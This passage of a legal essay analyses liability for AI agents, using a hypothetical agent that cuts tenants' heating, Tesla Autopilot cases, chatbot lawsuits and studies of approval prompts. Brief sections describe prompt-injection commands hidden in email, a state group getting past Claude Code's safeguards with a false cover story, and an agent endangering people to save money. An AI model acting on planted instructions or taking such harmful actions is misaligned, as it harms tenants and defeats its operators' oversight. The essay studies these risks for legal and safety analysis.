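The two sides again describe the misuse at different levels of generality. Joshi means that some violent person was bound to ask ChatGPT for help, while OpenAI means that it knew nothing about this one. OpenAI's description is a good defence against a claim that it should have alerted somebody, since a company can't report a plan it hasn't noticed. It is less convincing against a design claim, because designers plan for kinds of users, not named individuals. Joshi's case on causation also looks stronger than the one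 in *Stahlecker*, where a failed tyre only put the victim in the murderer's path. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped with the crime itself. OpenAI could still argue that the gunman would have found the same information elsewhere and that his decision to kill outweighs anything ChatGPT did.

Once someone has told a developer about a particular user, the developer can't claim it could not have known. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account as soon as it heard about the situation, the day before she sued, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. A San Francisco judge ordered the account to stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In such a case, who knew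 what and when may matter more than any general theory of foreseeability.

Whether misuse helps the developer also depends on who the victim is. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and separate lawsuits blame ChatGPT for each death. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case about Soelberg's suicide while a state court handled the case about his mother's killing, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If OpenAI proves that Soelberg misused ChatGPT, that could reduce what his estate recovers. OpenAI can't reduce the claim over Adams's death by arguing that she was careless with ChatGPT, unless she used it too. It would have to argue instead that her son's act was the real cause. The tenant in the heating case is in much the same position as Adams.

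### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The closest precedent for someone who fails to supervise an agent is a driver who fails to supervise a driver-assistance system. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. In both cases, the machine works continuously and the person has the dull task of watching for errors.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light, but the car went straight through at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

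McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in a federal court in Miami. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. They also claimed that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately, and that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements had made people trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

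Tesla blamed only the driver, McGee. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. The company also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

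McGee was extremely careless, and the jurors thought he was twice as much to blame as Tesla. They still held Tesla liable, because its attention checks were meant to catch drivers losing concentration. A jury could reason the same way about a landlord who stops watching an agent.

However, the developer in the heating case has two advantages that Tesla lacked. Its confirmations were on by default, and nothing in the facts suggests that it exaggerated what its agent could do. More than four fifths of what Tesla owed in *Benavides* was punitive damages for its own conduct, so the case doesn't mean that inattentive supervisors generally cost developers hundreds of millions of dollars.

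### Verdicts for Tesla

Tesla had won earlier trials. In one, Justine Hsu said that her Model S swerved into a kerb in Los Angeles while Autopilot was on, and that the airbag then injured her face. In April 2023 a jury found for Tesla on every claim. Jurors told reporters afterwards that the company had clearly warned drivers that the car couldn't drive itself.

In October 2023, a jury in Riverside County, California, heard a lawsuit over the death of Micah Lee, whose Tesla Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 miles per hour and hit a tree. His two passengers were also suing. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could tell whether Autopilot had been on. The jurors found no manufacturing defect.

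These verdicts conflict less with *Benavides* than they seem to. The jurors in Hsu's case were deciding whether to compensate a driver, whose job was to watch the road, while Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not agreed to anything. The Riverside jurors considered a departure from Tesla's own specifications, not whether Tesla should have designed the system differently. Trials are also an unrepresentative sample because some cases settle first. In April 2024, for example, just before jury selection, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who had died while using Autopilot.

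### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people often blame the nearest human when an automated system fails, even though that person may have had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, lost control. Calling the crash pilot error can draw attention away from the design, which handed over control at a very difficult moment.

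Suppose the landlord had kept the confirmations on and told a caretaker to answer them. The agent sends 200 requests a day, nearly all of them trivial. By January the caretaker is approving each one within a second, including the one that shuts off the boilers. The developer could use its logs to show that a human approved the shutdown. But anyone who designs a system that sends 200 requests a day should expect careless approvals, and recital 31 of the directive gives a lack of concentration as an example of misuse that manufacturers must plan for.

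Elish's idea is a useful reminder to look beyond the nearest human when assigning blame, but a court can't use it to decide how much blame that human deserves. McGee could have watched the road but chose to look for his phone, so putting most of the fault on him wasn't unfair. The caretaker had a much harder task. A fair comparison would consider how much time, information and practical power each person had to prevent the accident, and the landlord who turned off the confirmations had plenty of all three.

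### Which misuse of an agent is foreseeable?

Courts have little experience with misuse of agents, so the assessments in this table are predictions based on the cases about machines, cars and chatbots.

| Misuse | How foreseeable it is | Likely value as a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent a vague goal | Nearly certain | Very low |
| Granting more permissions than the task needs | Very likely, especially if setup is easier that way | Low |
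| Approving requests without reading them | Very likely once requests are frequent | Low, unless the request was rare and clearly alarming |
| Turning safeguards off | Likely if the developer supplies a switch, less so if the customer has to build a workaround | Moderate |
| Letting the agent read instructions planted by an attacker | Likely in general, though not in the exact wording | Low against the victim |
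| Using the agent to commit a crime | Likely across all users, hard to predict for any one of them | High, unless the developer knew about the user or lacked ordinary safeguards |

Giving an agent a vague goal is hardly misuse, because people buy agents so that they don't have to spell out every step. Granting excessive permissions is similar. If an agent asks for access to everything during setup and most customers agree, the developer has largely chosen those permissions itself. The developer has a stronger defense if it offered narrow permissions and the customer took extra steps to widen them.

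Attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads barely involve the user. A landlord who lets an agent read the building's email is using it normally, even if one message contains a hidden command to turn the heating off. Developers know about the danger, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that such attacks are unlikely ever to be fully solved. A claimant can use that statement to help show that the harm was foreseeable, but the developer can also use it to argue that no available design would have stopped every attack.

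When the misuse is a deliberate crime, the quality of the developer's safeguards matters more than the fact that a criminal got past them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, partly by pretending to do defensive security testing. A developer that refuses obvious requests, looks for suspicious patterns and closes accounts can argue that only determined deception got past its safeguards. A developer whose product accepts any cover story has a much weaker defence, at least in America. In the EU, the word "lawful" in recital 46 could protect even a careless developer, unless another law required it to have safeguards.

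### Was the landlord's misuse foreseeable?

The developer in the heating case would struggle to show that it could not foresee what the landlord did, because it built the switch, wrote a warning about it and presumably could see how many customers used it.

Foreseeable misuse doesn't prove a defect, though. If few customers turn the confirmations off, locking every confirmation on may cost more than the harm it prevents, so the developer could lose the argument about misuse and still win under the risk-utility test. The tenant would do better to argue that the agent was defective because it lacked the cheaper lock, which covers only dangerous actions.

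If the tenant proves that defect, an American developer could still argue that the landlord caused the accident. That argument should fail, because the lock's purpose would have been to stop an unsupervised agent from doing something dangerous. The landlord's decision would then mainly affect how the loss is divided. Under Article 13 of the directive, it would not even reduce what the developer owes the tenant, because the landlord is a third party. If the landlord lived in the building and was the one hurt, the landlord's own fault could reduce the compensation or rule it out.

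The answer would change if the landlord had told the agent to make the flats too cold to live in so that the tenants would leave. An American court might treat that deliberate wrong as the real cause of the injury, and a European court could say that it was neither lawful nor reasonable use. The tenant could still ask why an agent with access to a heating system would carry out such an instruction.

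On the original facts, the landlord was careless but not malicious, so the developer would rely heavily on the warning in its manual, arguing that it made the landlord responsible for what followed.

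## Can a warning pass responsibility to the deployer?

A warning can pass some responsibility to the deployer, but under the newer American rule and the EU directive it doesn't excuse the developer for a danger it could reasonably have removed. The landlord in the heating case ignored a warning in the manual. How much that helps the developer depends on the information in the manual and on whether a safer agent was available at a reasonable cost.

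### What makes a warning adequate

Under the 1998 Restatement, a product is defective if a reasonable warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The warning has to name the danger, as in "the agent may shut off the heating, and people could be hurt." A landlord would learn almost nothing from "turning off confirmations may cause unexpected results." The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list every machine a customer might connect, but it can warn about equipment on which someone's health depends.

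A good warning may still be inadequate if it is in the wrong place. Defence lawyers writing for Mondaq advise AI companies that these claims often depend on how visible, timely and repeated a warning was, not just on whether the terms of service contained one. They suggest warning people at moments of heightened risk. For the heating agent, that would be when the landlord clicked the switch, or when the landlord connected the boilers with the confirmations already off.

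The warning must also reach someone who can act on it. The tenant could have bought an electric heater but couldn't have changed the agent's settings, so the landlord was the more useful person to warn.

Nobody has to warn about an obvious danger, and the developer might argue that everyone knows AI systems make mistakes. But the landlord could know that and still not realise that an agent might count a cold building as a success. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that because an AI system's output is probabilistic, it is hard to write a warning that discloses the uncertainty without overstating the risk or making the product less useful. The landlord may also miss the warning about heating if the manual contains forty warnings.

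### Would a better warning have changed anything?

The tenant must also prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the injury, which requires showing how the landlord would have reacted to a warning that nobody wrote.

The Texas Supreme Court's *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994) shows how a claimant can fail at this point. Ricardo Saenz was driving his employer's water truck when a rear tyre blew out and the truck overturned, with fatal results. General Motors had given instructions on how much the truck could carry, which somebody had ignored. The claimants argued that the instructions should have been better, but the court reversed the judgment against the company. The dissent objected that Texas law presumes people would have read and followed an adequate warning. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption with evidence that the user was, for example, drunk or "lax in judgment".

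The developer would likewise argue that the landlord, having ignored one warning, would probably have ignored a better one. The tenant's best answer is that people often disregard a vague warning but take a specific one seriously. The landlord could testify that they would have heeded a specific warning, though a jury might not believe a defendant who benefits from blaming the manual.

### When a warning can replace a safer design

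The two Restatements differ on how much a good warning protects the seller. Under comment j to section 402A, a seller that gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe when people follow the warning is not defective. Under that rule, the developer in the heating case would probably defeat a design claim, because the agent was safe enough with its confirmations on and the manual advised customers to leave them on.

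Comment l to section 2 of the 1998 Restatement takes nearly the opposite position. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than leave a significant part of the risk in place and warn about it. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes the comment's statement that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". An adequate warning will normally be enough only if no safer design is reasonable.

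Texas followed the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was trying to mount a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and left him with permanent brain damage. According to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*, he had seen a prominent label that warned against doing this and showed an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air. His lawyers argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design for the bead, the edge of the tyre that grips the rim. The manufacturer argued that he could have avoided the injury by following the warning. The Texas Supreme Court affirmed the decision in his favour, so an adequate warning did not by itself prove that the tyre was free of defects.

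This weakens the heating agent developer's position, because a lock limited to dangerous actions would be a similar alternative design. The tenant also has a stronger case than Martinez, who went ahead after seeing the label, because the tenant never saw the manual.

Recital 31 of the European Union's directive is close to comment l. Under it, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Courts must still consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a missing warning can count towards a defect. The words "otherwise defective" leave some room for a risk that nobody can remove, such as a side effect of a useful medicine. People may be entitled to expect only a clear warning about that risk.

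### Warning a professional instead of the public

The developer never warned the tenant, but American law sometimes lets a supplier warn a professional and rely on that person to protect others.

The best-known example is the learned intermediary rule, under which a drug manufacturer warns the prescribing doctor rather than the patient. Every state has adopted some version of it, according to the Drug & Device Law Blog, a defence-side publication. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) traces the rule to the assumptions that doctors have the knowledge to weigh a drug's risks, deal directly with patients and are best placed to give them personal advice.

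Similar rules cover other trades. Under the sophisticated user rule, a supplier needn't warn people about a danger their training has already taught them, such as the danger to an engineer of heating a refrigerant. The bulk supplier rule covers goods that the supplier can't label for each worker, such as solvent delivered by tanker. A warning to the factory may be enough if the supplier can reasonably expect the factory to pass it on.

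A developer can be wrong to expect a deployer to pass on a warning. In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Alm*, a Texas case, a cap flew off a soft-drink bottle and injured a man's eye. Alcoa had supplied the bottler's capping technology, and the court had to consider whether a warning to the bottler could satisfy Alcoa's duty to the consumer. A landlord who uses an AI agent with tenants is in the bottler's position, with the tenant as the consumer, and the developer has little reason to think that landlords tell their tenants about an agent's settings.

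A small clinic seems to fit the learned intermediary rule better than a landlord does. If an agent suggests doses and a doctor reviews each one, the rule may still protect the developer from a warning claim, as *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains, although scholars doubt that a doctor can properly judge a system whose reasoning is hidden. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that the rule fits generative AI badly even with this review, because a doctor is less able than the developer to notice when a model has invented a convincing chain of evidence. That argument is persuasive for invented evidence but less so for errors that medical training would expose, such as a dose ten times too high. If the agent sends doses straight to patients, the rule's justification disappears because no doctor is there to act on the warning.

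The landlord deals directly with the tenants and knows the building, but has no training comparable to a doctor's. Still, a landlord can understand that an agent may turn off the heating without understanding machine learning. The warning has to explain more to a deployer who knows less. A property company whose engineers configure agents for thousands of boilers might well count as a sophisticated user, and a short technical notice could be enough for it. Even then, the notice would answer only the claim about warnings, and the developer could still face the claim that it should have built the lock.

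### What developers tell their customers

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. This is nearly worthless as a warning about an agent, because it doesn't identify a danger or explain how to avoid it. A deployment guide is much better because it is written for the person who sets the permissions, and the EU's AI Act requires instructions of this kind for high-risk systems. A system card, the developer's published report on a new model's tests and known failures, can be very specific. But it is written mainly for specialists, and a landlord who bought the agent from a reseller may not know which model it uses.

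Anthropic's documents on Claude Code include both general and well-placed warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now reviews most actions in place of the user, but adds that for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself". That advice is useful, but it comes at the end of a long article. The older setting that turns off every permission prompt has "dangerously" in its name, so customers have to type the warning to use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the setting as "unsafe in most situations". Even with such a well-placed warning, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

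A developer that publishes such details also creates evidence against itself. If an accident follows, it can't claim it didn't know customers were skipping the checks. Competitors may also find it harder to claim ignorance, because a claimant can argue that any competent developer would have read the figures. This might discourage developers from being candid, but staying silent is also risky, because a court can order a developer to hand over the same test results and jurors may think it hid them.

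### Do people read approval prompts?

Studies from 2026 suggest that approval prompts often fail as warnings, even though they appear at the moment of decision, when a warning should be most effective.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each coding session, replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which caught 89 percent of the same commands. Still, its real customers also approve most permission prompts, 97 percent of them, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them. This suggests that people pay attention when they have something worth judging.

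People outside the software industry were more careful in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 unrequested ones, or 40 percent. They allowed most calls to an airport to confirm a flight but only about a fifth of the public posts announcing that the user was away, so they were clearly considering the consequences. But they had only 18 prompts to read, and a caretaker who faces 200 a day would probably behave more like Anthropic's testers.

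The wording of the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on a mixture of safe and unsafe requests from an agent. Volunteers who saw a short conventional prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the user's original instruction and a statement of what the action would do approved 24 percent. A plain log of the same facts brought the figure down to 32.5 percent, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The better prompt also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33.

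*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a technical command without explaining what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired or under pressure to deliver rather than growing more confident in the agent.

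A developer will struggle to argue that a click was an informed decision if the confirmation prompt read "set valve 3 to 0". Its defence would be much stronger if the prompt had read "this will turn off the heating in 24 flats tonight, and the forecast is minus 8".

### "Users can check for themselves"

In a ruling against Google reported in June 2026, a German court considered a related argument, though not in a product liability case. Two Munich publishing companies wanted to stop Google's AI-generated search summaries from associating them with scams. The summaries had confused them with other businesses, and none of the web pages Google linked to tied the companies to scams.

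In LG München I (2026), Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges of the Munich regional court replied that a company remains responsible for a statement even if readers could find out that it is false. The summary read like a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

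The ruling rests on the publishers' right to protect their reputation. The court granted an interim order against most of the statements and did not decide whether the software was defective. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal. On 1 June, another regional court rejected a perfume company's trademark claims over AI summaries that listed cheap imitations (LG Berlin II, 2026). It reasoned that the search company merely created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a trademark claim depends on whether the company used the brand in its own commercial communication, while the Munich court dealt with false claims that appeared in none of the sources.

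The Munich reasoning would still help the tenant by analogy, because a developer that expects customers to check every step of an agent's work removes much of the value of what it sold them. Like the tenant, the publishers were outsiders, and someone else's ability to check did not protect them. But the developer could point out that the landlord received a warning, whereas the judges found none in Google's summaries.

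### The warning in the heating case

If the manual warned only of "unexpected results", the tenant could probably show that the warning was inadequate, but might not persuade a court that this landlord would have followed a better one.

If a message at the switch instead warned that the agent could shut off the heating and injure people, the warning claim would probably fail. But in a state that follows comment l, the tenant could still argue that the developer should have locked the confirmations for dangerous actions.

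The message could also help the developer against that argument if it changed what customers did. On the earlier figures, the narrow lock costs 10,000 euros a year and prevents 20,000 euros of harm. If the message led more than half of the deployers who now turn the confirmations off to leave them on, the harm would fall below the cost of the lock, and leaving out the lock would no longer be a defect under the risk-utility test. The studies of approval prompts give some reason to doubt that a message would work so well, but customers would see this one only once, when they made an unusual choice, rather than many times a day.

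A European court could still find that tenants were entitled to the lock, no matter what message the landlord saw. The message would matter more in a dispute between the developer and the landlord, because a landlord who clicked past it could hardly deny understanding the danger.

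## When does a deployer become the manufacturer?

So far, the landlord in the heating case has been a customer who misused somebody else's product. But a deployer can become a manufacturer by changing an agent enough, or by building one from a model it has bought access to. In the EU, that makes it strictly liable for the agent's defects. In the US, strict liability rarely applies to deployers, because they don't usually sell the agents they use.

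### The companies behind an agent

The developer in the heating case sold a finished agent, and the landlord connected it to the boilers. Other agents involve more businesses. A model maker trains the underlying model and sells access to it. An agent builder adds the tools, the planning program and the confirmations. An integrator connects the agent to boilers and sells the package to property companies, one of which uses it to control the heating in an apartment block. If the heating shuts off and a tenant is hurt, the law may treat several of these businesses as manufacturers.

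A change by one company can cause problems in another's product. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital that links AI systems from four vendors. The first system scores each patient's risk before surgery, and that score sets how readily a later system raises an alarm on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A new version of a model could have the same effect on every agent that uses it.

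### Suppliers of parts in American law

Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a component supplier can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

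*McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), decided by the Supreme Court of Tennessee, also involved a disabled safeguard. Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each Komatsu press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. An unloading robot blocked the beam at the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Another company had drawn up the layout to the factory owner's specifications, and Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press.

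A federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked Tennessee's judges whether the state had a rule on component suppliers. They adopted section 5 but did not decide who should win. They reasoned that without the rule, suppliers would have to hire experts to check machines they had no part in designing. Designing a part specifically for the finished product can count as substantial participation, and so can playing a major role in choosing which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough.

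A model maker that sells the same model to everyone is in much the same position as Komatsu. The agent builder decides what the model may control and which actions need approval. But the first route is a greater risk to a model maker than to a press maker, because the agent's judgment comes from the model. A model that readily endangers people to save money may itself be defective, unlike a press that merely lacks a light curtain.

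The model maker would reply that it sells a general-purpose part. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* describes how Californian cases give more protection to suppliers of "building block" parts, which have many uses, than to suppliers of parts designed for a specific use. An appeals court relied on that distinction to revive an asbestos claim against makers of ship pumps and valves, although the state's Supreme Court later reversed the decision. Most language models look like building blocks, but the argument is weaker for a company that trains its model to operate equipment and advertises it for that purpose.

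An integrator that sells the finished heating agent is its manufacturer. A business that sells someone else's agent under its own name is liable as if it were the manufacturer. A landlord who only uses an agent is neither, no matter how much he alters it, though a few American bills would redefine these roles.

### Google's role in *Garcia*

The claim against Google over the chatbot app Character A.I. shows how these rules might apply to a model. The app's founders built language models at Google before leaving to start their company. Google argued that it had not supplied a part of the app or helped to integrate one.

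The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that similarity alone did not make Google a supplier. If Garcia meant only that the app used technology like that behind Google's LaMDA model, and Google had made that technology public, then Google had supplied nothing. The judge compared this to an earlier case in which a generic drug manufacturer's copying of other companies' labels did not make those companies its suppliers.

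But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development, and that the app was built on Google's architecture. She argued that Google had substantially participated because its cloud service provided specialised chips, without which the app would not have been a product. She blamed the model's human-like manner for her son's death. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer.

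The reasoning about the cloud service is the weakest part. Renting out computing power looks like the kind of technical service that does not count as substantial participation, and it is little evidence that Google helped decide how the chatbots would behave. Google's contribution of technology to the design is a better ground.

The court also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing. It found that a Supreme Court case about Twitter was different because anyone could use Twitter's services, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to this customer. That distinction favours a model maker that offers thousands of agent builders the same standard access. A model maker that sends its engineers to help a property company design a heating agent would be more exposed to such a claim and to liability under section 5.

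### Several manufacturers under the directive

Article 4(10) of the European Union's directive counts three kinds of business as manufacturers. The first develops or produces a product. The second has somebody else design or make a product, or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. The third develops a product for its own use.

The third kind has no equivalent in American strict liability. Suppose a property company buys access to a model and builds its own heating agent. In Texas, an injured tenant would have to prove that the company was careless. In the EU, the company is the agent's manufacturer, even though it has never sold software. A family that builds an agent for its own house would not count as a manufacturer, because the agent's first use has to be in the course of a commercial activity.

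Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled the component's integration. Control includes consenting to a third party's updates. An agent builder that lets a model maker install new versions automatically is therefore liable if a faulty version makes the agent dangerous, even though the builder wrote none of the faulty code.

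Under Article 11(1)(f), a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A model maker could use this defence if the agent builder had left out every confirmation step. It would have more trouble if the model had misread a clear temperature reading, because that defect is in the model itself. Many accidents will involve both a poor judgment by the model and the lack of any check on it, and each company will blame the other's work.

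If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer that places its product on the EU market is also liable, even if it designed nothing. A German integrator that resells an American company's agent could be liable as an importer. A landlord who subscribes directly to the American service is not an importer, because he isn't placing anything on the market.

### When a change is substantial

A business also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law sets a threshold for what is substantial, that threshold applies. Otherwise, under Article 4(18) of the European Union's directive, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the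 nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Recital 39 is looser, since it would count a change in risk profile alone, but the article should prevail.

The first condition means a deployer's liability can depend on the developer's assessment of the agent, which the deployer may never have seen. A developer that assessed its agent for use with any household equipment has foreseen boilers, while one that considered only email and calendars has not. Schnurr makes a similar point about the EU's AI Act, under which a company's choice of how broadly to assess a system affects who must reassess it later. Developers may be tempted to write narrow assessments, but a tenant could then ask why the developer of a general-purpose agent didn't consider heating.

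The words "outside the manufacturer's control" are harder to apply. Since the ability to supply updates counts as control, on a literal reading nobody but the developer could ever substantially modify an agent that runs on the developer's servers, and the rule would hardly apply to cloud software. A more sensible reading relies on the other part of the definition, so that the test is whether the developer made, authorised or consented to the particular change.

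The tenant doesn't always gain if a court treats the landlord as a manufacturer. The landlord becomes strictly liable, but the finding also implies that the developer did not control the change, so the developer can argue that its agent was safe until the landlord altered it.

### From system prompts to rebranding

No court has yet applied these rules to agents, so the answers below are predictions about a business that uses an agent in the EU.

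A deployer probably doesn't become a manufacturer by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions it gives an agent, because developers expect customers to write these prompts. The answer is less clear if the prompt is designed to bypass the model's safeguards. Schnurr includes prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that could alter the risks of a high-risk system. A company that builds an agent from a bare model may have developed a new product, since its prompt and tools are a large part of the agent, but it is unsettled how much work that takes.

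Adding tools can create a serious new hazard, such as the ability to turn off a boiler. Whether this is a substantial modification depends mostly on what the developer foresaw. A deployer that uses a connector from the developer's own catalogue should not become a manufacturer, but one that writes its own connector to equipment the developer never considered probably does. Article 11(1)(g) still lets that deployer avoid liability if it proves that the defect was in a part its change did not affect, such as the model's ability to read a forecast.

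Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the deployer's own data, is the technical change most likely to make a deployer the manufacturer. It alters the model's behaviour and can weaken safeguards that the deployer never meant to touch. A deployer that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own computers is probably a manufacturer if the developer did not foresee the change and the change increases the risk. It would also struggle to use the defence that the defect lies in a part its change did not affect, because fine-tuning can alter parameters throughout the model. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, the deployer has a good argument that the developer authorised the change and kept control of the model.

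The AI Act has a quite different threshold for modified models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm article, discusses the European Commission's guidance, under which a modification can create a new general-purpose model if it uses a third of the original's computing power. Hardly any deployer will come near that. Even a deployer that does has duties only for the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Computing power is a poor guide to liability for accidents, because fine-tuning that uses very little of it can still make an agent dangerous.

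In the heating case, the landlord disabled a safeguard. This increased the risk, but the developer had supplied the switch and warned about it, so the developer had evidently foreseen the change and arguably authorised it. The landlord is therefore probably not a manufacturer, and the tenant would have to sue him for carelessness. The tenant could still use recital 39's looser wording to argue that he is one. That argument would be stronger if the confirmations could not be switched off and the landlord had written a program to approve them all.

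The clearest case is an integrator that sells the agent under its own name, which makes it a manufacturer even if it changes nothing else. It is less certain whether a landlord becomes one by merely giving tenants an app with the building's name on it. According to Recital 36, the rule exists because putting a brand on a product gives the impression that the brand's owner was involved in making it, and few tenants would think that their landlord writes software. A visible notice naming the real developer would help the landlord's case.

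Using the agent for a purpose that the developer excluded is probably misuse rather than modification, because the software stays the same. A landlord who used the agent to control heating despite the developer's ban would be careless, but wouldn't become a manufacturer. Article 4(18) gives the opposite view some support because it includes changes of purpose, and under the AI Act a new purpose can be enough to change a company's role.

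In America, such changes matter mainly for the original supplier's defence. Under a New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Strict products liability; component part*, a substantial change to a part frees its supplier from liability only if the change itself was a cause of the harm. If the landlord had fine-tuned the agent to write politer emails, that change would not have freed the developer from liability for the heating failure.

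### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act also divides responsibility between businesses, but to prevent accidents, and it gives victims no right to compensation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes.

Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties. They must manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and test its accuracy. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A landlord who ignored the manual for a high-risk heating agent and left nobody in charge would have broken several of these rules.

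The landlord's agent is probably not high-risk, though. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of heating, but it groups heating with water, gas and electricity as critical infrastructure. That suggests the entry covers a city's heating network rather than one building's boilers.

Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes another system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still share documentation, known failure modes and technical access unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn the system into a high-risk one. The directive does not transfer responsibility in this way, and a developer whose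 agent was defective from the start remains liable even if a customer has also become a manufacturer.

Developers therefore have a reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, a provider could not rely on such an exclusion if its advertising or examples promoted the excluded use. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate ones on Article 25.

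Schnurr points out that Article 25 fits agents badly because the switch of roles depends on somebody deciding to change a system's purpose. Suppose a landlord asks a general-purpose agent to reduce unpaid rent, and the agent starts scoring applicants' creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use. Neither the landlord nor the developer chose that purpose.

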